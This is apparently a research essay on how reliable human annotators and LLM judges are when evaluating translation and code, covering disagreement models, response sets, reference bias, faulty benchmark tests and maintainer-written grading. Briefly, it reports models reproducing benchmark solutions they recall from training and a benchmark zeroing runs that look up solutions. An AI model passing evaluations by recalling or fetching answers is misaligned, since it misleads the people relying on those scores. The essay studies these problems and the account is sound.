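To find out what judges and developers valued differently, the researchers had a language model list differences between the answers, such as better error handling or clearer names. They added criteria written by people, and a language model recorded which answer in each pair did better on each criterion. The researchers then used these records to fit one logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's choices. The size of a criterion's coefficient shows how strongly it predicts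 those choices.

Across the three settings, judges and developers differed significantly on eight criteria. In completion, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked as intended and too little to whether it was explicit and clear. In editing, they often gave clarity less weight than did developers, who wanted precise changes. In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones that fitted their situation. The method finds patterns in the choices but can't prove that a criterion caused those choices, especially since a language model decided which answer was clearer or more robust.

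The preferences also help explain why training models to judge didn't solve the problem. The four models trained specifically as judges were not reliably better than general models, and they were more likely to change their choice when the answers were reordered. Among the general models, accuracy was mostly 8 to 24 points higher on consistent pairs than on all pairs, though for Llama 3.1 in chat the difference was 39. Much of the judges' error therefore came from inconsistency, which a developer can detect without human ratings.

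## Why annotators disagree, and how the causes are told apart

A developer can measure how inconsistent an automatic judge is by running it again on the same outputs. The same test works on people, but researchers seldom pay annotators to rate the same outputs twice. Without repeat ratings, researchers have difficulty telling a careless answer from a firm opinion.

### Five causes of disagreement

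| Cause | Translation example | Code example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator overlooks a missing "not". | A reviewer reads "less than" as "less than or equal to". | The same person gives a different answer on a second look. |
| Unclear guidelines | The instructions don't specify whether a wrong *Sie* is a major or a minor error. | The scale asks how helpful a snippet is, but not whether it should help an expert or a beginner. | Scores move closer together once the researchers add a rule. |
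| Missing context | The annotator sees one sentence and can't tell whether the writer and reader are close colleagues. | The request doesn't mention whether the list can be empty. | Scores move closer together once annotators see the thread or the rest of the program. |
| Stable severity | One annotator deducts more than the others from nearly every translation. | One reviewer scores every function a point lower. | The annotators' average scores differ on the same items. |
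| Stable values | One annotator prefers literal wording and another prefers natural wording. | One reviewer prefers short code and another prefers explicit checks. | The difference recurs in repeat ratings, even with clear rules and full context. |

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* makes a similar distinction between missing context and unclear guidelines. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept.

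It is rarely possible to tell from a score alone why an annotator gave it. The lenient reviewer who gave the averaging function 5 out of 5 may have failed to notice that it crashes on an empty list, which would be a slip. Three other possible explanations would not be slips: the reviewer may not have known whether the list could be empty, may have thought that the scale covered only what the request mentioned, or may believe that callers should check the input first.

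### What repeat ratings add

A simple model treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = item quality + rater severity + rater-by-item preference + momentary error

Item quality here means the item's expected rating, so it includes any opinion that all the annotators share. Severity raises or lowers all of one person's ratings by the same amount. A rater-by-item preference is one person's reaction to one item that, unlike momentary error, would recur if they rated the item again.

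Suppose that quality has a variance of 0.5 across items, preference 0.2 and error 0.2. If two annotators rate the same items, severity has no effect on their correlation. Their ratings have only quality in common, while two ratings of an item by the same person also share that person's preference:

two annotators: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.56

one annotator, twice: (0.5 + 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.78

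The correlation between annotators is 0.56, which is 0.44 short of 1. Half of that shortfall (from 0.56 to 0.78) comes from stable preference, and the other half (from 0.78 to 1) comes from error.

The table compares this panel with two others that have the same quality variance. The last column gives the correlation two annotators would have if each rated every item many times and averaged the ratings, which would remove momentary error.

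| Preference variance | Error variance | Two annotators | One annotator, twice | Two annotators, after many repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

If each annotator rates every item once, all three panels have the same inter-annotator agreement, and so the same correlation ceiling. Adding annotators would not distinguish the panels, because each new person brings both new preferences and new errors. Repeat ratings do distinguish them, and also show whether greater care could increase agreement. Greater care could bring the third panel into full agreement but would not increase agreement in the first.

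Measuring severity doesn't require repeat ratings, because annotators' averages show it. Severity matters more when annotators divide the items among themselves. In that case, with a severity variance of 0.1, two sets of ratings by different people would correlate at 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.50 instead of 0.56.

The preference term combines several causes. An annotator who always treats a wrong *Sie* as a major error may be interpreting vague instructions in their own way, making the same guess about missing context each time, or holding a firm view about politeness. Researchers have to change one thing, such as the rule or the amount of context, and collect new ratings to separate these causes.

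### How consistent annotators are with themselves

The two sets of repeat ratings for translation give conflicting results. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, annotators' ESA scores correlated less with their own scores from two months earlier (0.40) than two groups' scores did with each other (0.48).

According to the model, this shouldn't happen, because a person shares at least as much with their earlier self as with someone else. Taken literally, the ESA figures put the share of stable preference at −0.08. This may be because the groups were not equally careful. If the group that repeated its work had about twice the error variance of the other, the correlations could be 0.40 and 0.48 even if nobody had any preferences. Annotators' standards may also have drifted over the two months, and the model counts such drift as error.

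Some habits lasted under MQM, where annotators were more likely to mark major errors in segments they had marked before than in segments another group had marked.

Zouhar and colleagues' test of contrastive ESA suggests that stable differences between annotators matter more than momentary error. If the differences within and between annotators have distributions with the same bell shape, momentary error's share of the variance between annotators is the square of the within-annotator difference divided by the between-annotator difference. In the smaller of the two experiments, annotators differed from themselves by 5 to 6 points and from each other by 13.4 to 15.9, so momentary error would account for 10% to 20% of the variance, and severity and preference for the rest. In the larger experiment, momentary error's share could be anywhere from 16% to 68%.

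The time between ratings probably explains part of the contrast. When duplicates appear in the same campaign, as they did in Zouhar and colleagues' study, memory makes annotators seem more consistent than they are. A gap of two months can make them seem less consistent than they are. A week or two would be a reasonable compromise.

For code, the closest figure to a measure of intra-annotator agreement is METR's 68% acceptance rate for patches that projects had already merged, but a different maintainer may have made the original decision. The kappa of 0.26 between graders of CoNaLa snippets is also hard to interpret. The graders may have had firm but different ideas of what makes a snippet helpful, or they may have been likely to grade many snippets differently a week later. Having them regrade a few hundred snippets would have distinguished these explanations.

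### Whether disagreement is information or error

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers should stop treating disagreement as noise to average away. A single correct label makes sense for whether an image contains a bird, but less sense for whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no in reply to "Everything ok?" Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be right. As evidence that such variation is common, Plank cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in which annotators plausibly differed on a fifth or more of the items.

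A majority vote discards the minority's labels, and some researchers remove contested items altogether. Plank objects that removal wastes data and can make the trained models worse. Researchers can instead publish every annotator's labels, along with information about the annotators and how they worked, and compare the spread of a model's predictions with the spread of human labels. If four reviewers give a function 5, 5, 1 and 1, a judge that predicts an even split between 5 and 1 would score much better by this measure than one that predicts a 3.

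Plank treats differences caused by lapses of attention as errors rather than legitimate variation, and calls separating the two an important challenge that researchers have largely overlooked. The dispute is therefore about how much disagreement is worth keeping.

Better instructions may remove much of the disagreement. *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a Fleiss' kappa (an extension of kappa to more than two raters) of only 0.307 among people judging whether patches were valid. The researchers found that a shared, high-quality rubric largely resolved the inconsistency.

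In a 2026 study, raters gave over 2,400 ratings of code in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and Swift for qualities such as readability, modularity and style. They worked either without help or with rubric-based AI feedback, which was meant to clarify the guidelines but leave the decision to them. With feedback, Cronbach's alpha rose by up to 0.19.

Cronbach's alpha, a different coefficient from Krippendorff's, estimates the reliability of the panel's combined scores. If all raters' scores have the same variance, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the same value. For a panel of three, a rise from 0.60 to 0.79 would then mean that the average correlation between two raters had risen from 0.33 to 0.56, which is a large improvement.

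The researchers attribute the gains to less ambiguity and conclude that the feedback preserved valuable differences of judgement. But agreement also rises when annotators all move towards similar advice, even if the advice is bad. Suppose an AI gives each item a random score with the same variance as the human ratings, and everyone on the panel whose members correlate at 0.56 averages their own rating with the AI's. Their correlation with one another rises to 0.78, while the correlation of their ratings with item quality falls from 0.75 to 0.53.

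Real feedback is better than random, so this is an extreme case, but a higher alpha alone can't show whether raters understood the rubric better or deferred to the AI. With feedback, ratings of readability and understandability correlated at 0.85, which may be because raters applied the criteria more coherently or because the feedback led them to treat the two qualities as one.

Researchers could test for deference by including some deliberately wrong feedback and checking how often raters follow it. They could also give one group the rubric without the AI, or ask raters to score new code after the feedback stops. Raters who had learned the rubric should continue to agree. Deference matters when testing automatic judges, because a judge built on the same AI would match ratings that the AI had influenced.

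A rubric can also produce agreement by settling a question that had two defensible answers. If it requires every function to handle empty input, both reviewers will mark down the averaging function. The lenient reviewer is then applying someone else's standard, so the lower score doesn't prove that the original 5 was a mistake.

Clearer instructions don't always improve agreement. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve it. Oliva and colleagues' labellers discussed the rules weekly, but this didn't reliably raise their agreement.

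If annotators changed their minds when asked to review their choices, that would be better evidence that some disagreement is error. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) report such a review in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*. Annotators saw an English text and two French translations and chose the more literal one. "J'ai d'autres poissons à frire", for example, translates "I have other fish to fry" word for word but isn't a French idiom. The annotators agreed on 74.6% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53.

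The researchers had also developed automatic measures of literalness. The one that best matched the annotators' choices converts the source text and the translation into lists of numbers and compares them. When the researchers reviewed the pairs on which annotators disagreed, they found that the automatic results consistently fitted a principled definition of literalness and resolved the question for the annotator.

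This suggests that oversight caused some of the disagreement. But Marmonier and colleagues don't report how many pairs they reviewed. The annotators were also the researchers and their colleagues, who may have tended to trust their own measures. Literalness is also easier to define than quality. Two translators can agree that one version is more literal and still disagree about which is better, and an automatic measure of literalness can't resolve that disagreement.

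### Estimating stable opinions from repeat labels

Gordon and colleagues developed the disagreement deconvolution to remove momentary error from labels while keeping stable differences of opinion. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the flip rate, f, which is the probability that a label differs from the annotator's primary label.
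2. Use f to adjust the share of annotators behind each label.
3. Draw a new set of labels for each item from the adjusted shares, preferably at least ten.
4. Score the program against all of these labels instead of against the majority.

For yes-or-no labels, f follows from how often people contradict themselves. Two labels by the same person differ if exactly one of them is a flip, so the rate of self-contradiction is r = 2f(1 − f), which gives

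f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few datasets have enough repeat labels to calculate this for each item, so the researchers group items by how evenly they split the annotators and estimate one flip rate per group. They then calculate

adjusted share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

and set any negative result to zero.

For example, six of ten reviewers might accept a patch and four reject it. In a large collection of comments labelled as toxic or not, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that split annotators about this evenly. If the same rate applied to patches, f would be 17.7%, and the adjusted shares would be 65% for accepting and 35% for rejecting. (The paper's worked example gives 54% and 28% for the same figures, which its formula does not produce.) A judge that accepted the patch would agree with about 65% of the reviewers' stable opinions, the most that any single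 verdict could achieve.

The researchers applied the method to a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. Its accuracy against the majority is 100%, so any loss of accuracy against individual labels comes from disagreement between people. The table shows its accuracy against individual labels before and after the adjustment, and how much of the disagreement the method removed as error.

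| Task | Source of flip rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | Patterns in labels | 49.1% | 62.6% | 27% |
| Adult content on web pages | Repeat labels | 79.1% | 79.5% | 2% |
| Adult content on web pages | Patterns in labels | 79.1% | 83.5% | 21% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Patterns in labels | 98.7% | 99.7% | 77% |
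| Object in an image | Patterns in labels | 90.1% | 91.1% | 10% |

Where repeat labels were missing, the researchers used patterns among annotators who label alike to predict each person's labels, and counted wrong predictions as flips. For adult content, this method gave an average flip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeat labels. It probably counted some stable opinions as errors, because a person with unusual but firm opinions is hard to predict from other people's labels.

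For toxic comments, the researchers measured how often a program ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A real classifier scored 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against the adjusted labels. The imaginary majority classifier scored only 0.734 against the adjusted labels, so a better model could hardly have improved the result.

The researchers checked the method on 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking that person's most common answer as the primary label. The adjustment closed 27.4% of the gap between the unadjusted accuracy and the accuracy calculated from these primary labels.

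The method can also erase a correct minority opinion. If one reviewer in ten notices the crash on an empty list and the flip rate for similar items is above 10%, the adjusted share for that reviewer's verdict is zero. The method also keeps the errors of a person who misreads the guidelines in the same way every time, because that person's primary label is stable.

### Letting annotators accept several ratings

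Repeat ratings can't distinguish a mistake from indifference between acceptable answers. A translator who considers both *Sie* and *du* acceptable may choose one today and the other next month without making a mistake either time. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their method, which gives a program no credit for an answer the annotator would also have accepted.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking annotators to mark every rating they consider reasonable. They call these ratings a response set. For a yes-or-no question, the response set can be "yes", "no" or both. The usual forced choice permits only one answer, so an annotator who would accept either has to pick one, and people and LLM judges may pick differently.

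An invented example shows how this can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Annotators decide whether each of 100 functions has a serious fault. For 40 functions, they consider both answers reasonable, but when they have to choose, they give the programmer the benefit of the doubt and answer "no".

| Number of functions | Answers people consider reasonable | People's forced choice | Judge A | Judge B |
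|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Only "yes" | Yes | Yes for all 30 | Yes for 20, no for 10 |
| 30 | Only "no" | No | No for all 30 | No for 20, yes for 10 |
| 40 | Both | No | Yes for all 40 | No for all 40 |

Judge B matches the forced choices on 80 functions and judge A on 60, so judge B scores higher on the usual comparison. But judge B gives 20 answers that people consider unreasonable, while judge A gives none. If the team wants to hold back every function that might reasonably count as seriously faulty, judge A correctly identifies all 70, while judge B flags 20 of them, along with 10 that are fine.

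Forced choice also hides how many functions are in doubt. Going by the human labels, 30 of the 100 functions have a serious fault, although people would accept that description for 70. Many sets of acceptable answers can produce the same forced choices, so no calculation can recover the missing information from them alone.

Guerdan and colleagues examined how much this could matter for five language models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The original annotators had to choose a single label, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who did not choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. They then checked how often each model made the same decision as people about which comments to remove. The best judge depended on the assumed share, which nobody had measured. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best when the share was 20% or less. At 40%, its agreement with people was only 42%,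 while Mistral Small's was 100%, up from 6% when the share was zero. Mistral Small apparently called nearly every comment toxic, which became correct once the assumed standard was strict enough.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The researchers modelled the human response sets instead of collecting them, so this figure indicates how large the loss could be, and it could be much smaller in a particular translation or code test.

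In simulations, random human error affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did. Errors in human labels make the comparison noisier for every judge but usually don't favour one over another, whereas forced choice can favour whichever judge resolves doubtful cases as people do. Error still affected the labels themselves. With one rating per item, 30% of the decisions to allow or remove an output differed from those the whole population of raters would have made.

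The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. In the simulations, one rating per item with this option worked as well as three without it. If that isn't practical, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets and comparing how often people and the judge accept each possible rating. Teams with existing forced-choice data can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample, then estimate how people choose when they would accept more than one rating. In a translation test, having both answers would distinguish annotators who reject *Sie* from those who accept it but prefer *du*.

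## Whether the human panel measures the right thing

Repeat ratings and response sets show more clearly what annotators think, but annotators can be consistent, agree with one another and still be wrong about quality. For example, three reviewers might all overlook the averaging function's crash on an empty list and give it a 5. Their ratings are reliable if similar reviewers would give them again, but valid only if they measure what they are meant to, which here is whether the function works.

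Adding annotators reduces random error but not an error that all of them share. Suppose that quality contributes a variance of 0.3 to each person's ratings, a shared taste for literal wording contributes another 0.3, and individual noise contributes 0.4. If the taste is unrelated to quality, the average of four people's ratings has

reliability = (0.3 + 0.3) / (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.86

correlation with quality = √(0.3 / 0.7) = 0.65

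With an unlimited number of annotators, the panel's reliability would reach 1, but its correlation with quality would reach only 0.71. A judge that measured quality perfectly and a judge that measured only literalness would each correlate at 0.65 with the panel of four, so we can't tell from the panel's ratings which judge is better.

### Two panels that rated the same summaries

One example of reliable ratings that may not be valid comes from news summarization rather than translation or code. SummEval (Fabbri et al., 2021) contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rate the same summaries and compared its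 scores with the experts' average and the crowdworkers' average.

| Pearson correlation | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge with crowd | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts with crowd | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The judge would seem fairly good to a team that had only the expert ratings and useless to a team that had only the crowd's. Each crowdworker's ratings could be predicted quite well from the other four's, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

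Using a larger model didn't improve the correlation with the crowd, which stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 across six models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 across the same models, though not steadily.

Correcting for noise in the ratings makes almost no difference. For coherence, the experts' average has a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd's 0.83, so the correlation ceilings are 0.89 and 0.91. Dividing the judge's correlations by these ceilings gives 0.64 for the experts and 0.03 for the crowd. A team that had only the crowd's ratings could not detect this gap from the reliability figures.

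A team that chose its raters by agreement could have picked the crowdworkers over the experts. According to Fabbri and colleagues' figures, which Narayanan quotes, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.41 among the experts in their first round. The experts then rated the summaries again while able to see one another's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. The second round may have corrected mistakes, but the experts' final ratings weren't independent, so the higher alpha probably overstates their reliability.

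Narayanan calculated how much of the variance in the ratings was associated with the system that wrote the summary. For the experts, the share was between 18% and 34%, depending on the quality rated. For the crowd, it was about 1%, which is what chance would produce, so the crowd's ratings would be of almost no use in a benchmark that ranks summarisation systems. The article being summarised explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's ratings, against about 6% expected by chance.

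Neither overall quality nor summary length explains the crowdworkers' ratings. Fabbri and colleagues had noticed that crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities. If they had simply been rating overall quality, their overall scores should have followed the experts', but the correlation was only 0.07. Their ratings were also almost unrelated to the length of the summary. Narayanan leaves the cause open and warns against concluding that crowdworkers are careless, since the two panels followed different procedures.

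A data-processing mistake would produce much the same pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong systems' summaries of the right articles, the five ratings of each summary would still agree with one another and vary by article, but they would be unrelated to the system, the length or the experts' ratings. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published alphas. That check can't detect such a mistake, because the mistake would keep each group of five ratings together. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Having new crowdworkers rate a few dozen of the summaries would be a cheap test.

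The share of variance in ratings associated with the system is a useful check that reliability can't replace. But a panel can pass this check without being valid. For example, crowdworkers who prefer literal translations would pass easily if some translation systems were more literal than others.

Narayanan cites Freitag and colleagues' re-annotation of WMT's 2020 translations as a precedent, because some automatic metrics there also followed the professionals' ratings more closely than the crowd's. Few datasets allow the same test on single outputs. Of the 13 that Narayanan examined, only SummEval covered several systems and had two identifiable panels with enough separate ratings of the same items. The result comes from one dataset, one family of models and one style of prompt, so it can't show how often panels differ this much.

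### How a reference translation affects annotators

The materials given to annotators can bias them all in the same way. In many translation evaluations, annotators have worked from a human reference translation instead of the source text. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of reference changes the scores.

One study used machine translations of 100 Chinese sentences into English. Each sentence also had four professional reference translations. Twenty native English speakers, all translators or researchers in related fields, worked in four groups of five. Every group rated the same machine translations but compared them with a different reference. Annotators scored how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 for none to 5 for all. Five other people, who knew Chinese, compared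 the machine translations with the source text.

One of the machine translations was "But all this is beyond the control of you."

| Reference shown to the group | Average score for this translation | Group's average score for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| "But all this is beyond your control." | 3.4 | 1.98 |
| "However, you cannot choose yourself." | 2.0 | 2.34 |
| "However, not everything is up to you to decide." | 2.0 | 2.56 |
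| "But you can't choose that." | 2.8 | 2.74 |

The group whose reference had nearly the same wording as the machine translation gave that translation the highest score, even though the group gave the lowest scores overall. Differences in how strictly the groups scored therefore can't explain this case. They may explain some of the variation in the last column, since each average comes from only five people.

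Average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.197 between annotators who saw the same reference, 0.163 between those who saw different references and 0.190 between those who saw the source. Fomicheva and Specia found the small gap between the first two figures statistically significant. However, they estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing pairs from the same group of annotators, which doesn't show how much the result would vary with other annotators.

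If the whole panel sees one reference, as is usual, researchers can't detect the bias by measuring agreement. In this experiment, people who saw the same reference agreed with each other about as well as people who saw the source. A panel can therefore agree well even if it marks down every correct translation whose wording differs from the reference, and an automatic metric that rewards similarity to that reference will then look better than it should.

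The experiment probably exaggerates the usual size of the effect, because Fomicheva and Specia chose sentences for which the machine translation was much more similar to some references than to others. Ma and colleagues disputed their conclusion in 2017, so the finding isn't settled. Showing annotators the source text avoids the problem, but requires people who know both languages.

### Checking verdicts on code by running it

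Researchers can check a verdict on code without asking another person. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), eight language models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions from the CoderEval benchmark. The same models had written most of the functions, and people the rest. Each judge received the task description and the function, but no reference solution, and had to decide whether the function was correct. The researchers then ran the benchmark's tests on each function.

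The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge's verdicts and the test results, using the prompt that worked best overall for GPT-4-turbo.

| Judge | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.16 | 0.09 |
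| GPT-4-turbo | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Even GPT-4-turbo did only slightly better than chance. In Java, it accepted 72% of the functions that passed the tests, but also 50% of those that failed. In Python, it accepted 46% of those that passed and 35% of those that failed. The results were much the same for functions that didn't depend on code outside the standard library, so missing context wasn't the main problem.

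GPT-4-turbo also accepted only about 53% of the human-written Java functions, although all of them passed the tests. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human-written code is less natural to language models. Task difficulty may also have contributed, since the model-written functions that passed were probably for easier tasks on average.

These results show that the judges were poor at assessing correctness, but no programmers judged the same functions, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. The models are also old, but *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* finds that language models still struggle to verify solutions to harder problems, whether they predict correctness directly or write tests. Combining the two approaches worked better than either alone.

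Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT models had accepted and used a program to make one random change to each, meant to introduce a bug. They also rewrote each function without changing what it did, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another.

Both models rejected at least 88% of the functions with planted bugs, but they also rejected many of the harmless rewrites. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of them in Java and 36% in Python, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 46% and 54%. Testing only with planted bugs would not have revealed that some of the models' apparent success may have come from a tendency to reject altered code rather than from understanding it.

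Planted bugs may also be easier to find than real ones. GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the Java functions that had failed the tests, but at most 12% of those with planted bugs. The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers planted bugs only in functions that the models had judged correctly.

### When the tests are wrong

Crupi and colleagues had to check CoderEval's tests before using them. Of the benchmark's 460 tasks, 59 had reference solutions that failed their own tests. In another nine, an empty function passed. The researchers then tried functions that only returned a fixed value, such as 0, and these passed in 18 more tasks. They removed all 86 tasks. Their check could catch only the weakest tests, since a function can be much better than an empty one and still be wrong.

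The researchers examined a sample of functions that a judge had accepted but that failed the tests. They attributed 27% of the judges' errors to ambiguous descriptions and don't consider these real failures by the judges. A function can follow a reasonable reading of the description and still fail because the person who wrote the tests had another in mind.

The same problem affected SWE-bench Verified, even though developers had screened its tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. The model o3 had failed to solve any of these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each audited task, and another team rechecked any faults they reported.

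The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%).** These required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%).** These checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
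- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. If none of these could be solved without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the solutions could score at most 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

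On some tasks, a pass may reflect what a model saw in training instead of how well it can program. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Three models from different developers could also reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

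It later withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers found 249 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. For 9.4% of all tasks, the fault human reviewers chose most often was tests that checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix. The agents' review gave this as the fault in only 4.1%.

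Tests, like a human panel, can be reliable without being valid. They give the same result every time, but a person decided what they should check and may have chosen wrongly. If a judge disagrees with a test, a programmer still has to read the request to find out which one is wrong.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the code

Even valid tests cover only part of what makes code good. According to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that tries to measure code quality more broadly. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers build tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

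For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria. Some are blocking, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets. Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria per task than the previous version. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place the request doesn't mention. The best model in the launch results, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

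The grading methods come largely from the first version, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. If a model has written its own tests, the grader checks that they fail on the original code, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed can't detect the bug. A language model grades qualities such as readability against the maintainer's instructions.

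Another language model can adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, which would address the `get_annotation` problem. But the result then depends on whether the model adapts the tests correctly, so running the code is no longer a fully independent check.

People check each task's grading before the task enters the benchmark. The maintainer tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the grader accepts it. The maintainer must also write four solutions of different quality that should receive different scores. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers solve a random sample themselves.

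These checks are good at finding loopholes and overly rigid criteria, but they don't measure how often the grader and a maintainer would agree about a new patch. Lu and colleagues don't report that figure, or how often two maintainers of the same project would agree. They report an 81% improvement on SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as a reduction in false positives and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications.

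One of their examples shows why agreement between maintainers matters. The task was to add a `LOG_WARNING` function to a C++ project and use it for every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but the maintainer had made it a blocking criterion to send the whole message through the function, because the directly printed lines would go to the wrong place if someone later changed where warnings appear. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a correction later, and no test of the program's present behaviour could show which maintainer was right.

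Code that a project has merged isn't a safe standard either. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because reviewers found unusual cases that the accepted code handled badly. In one task, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the accepted code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after human review. To keep models from looking up solutions, the benchmark has, since version 1.1, given a score of zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

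### What an outside check can settle

Running code can prove a human rating of correctness wrong if people agree on what the code should do. If the request for the averaging function had specified that the list could be empty, running it on an empty list would show that the reviewer who gave it a 5 was wrong. If the request left this open, the run would show only that the function crashes, which both reviewers might already know.

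Running code does not test whether it is readable. Researchers could instead ask programmers who have never seen the code to change it, and measure how long they take and how many mistakes they make. This would test one practical consequence of readability without relying on anyone's opinion of the style. But the results would depend on the change and on the programmers, since code that experts can change quickly may still confuse beginners.

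Researchers can plant errors in translations so that they know in advance which version is worse. Kocmi and colleagues did this by replacing part of a translation with random words. Kim and colleagues similarly knew which of their documents combined the work of several systems. In both cases, people's scores could be wrong regardless of anyone's taste.

A good test with planted errors would also include harmless changes, as Crupi and colleagues did with code. Researchers could remove a "not" from one copy of a translation and replace a word with an exact synonym in another. An annotator or judge that lowers both scores has not distinguished the error from the harmless change. The errors should also resemble those that translation systems make, since random words are much easier to spot than a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

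Planted errors can show whether an annotator notices a mistake, but not how many points to deduct for it. Knowing how the mistake affects readers would help. Researchers could test whether people can follow translated instructions or answer questions about a translated text. They would need one group that read the original, to show how hard the task is for anyone, and another that received no text, to show how much people can guess. If a missing "not" led readers to make a dangerous mistake, that would be better evidence of a major error than agreement among annotators.

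Such a test measures whether the reader understood the meaning, which is only part of translation quality. The colleague who receives "Können Sie mir die Datei schicken?" will send the file whether the message uses the formal *Sie* or the informal *du*. To find out whether the formal pronoun did any harm, researchers would have to ask the colleague how the message sounded, and the answer would be another human judgement.
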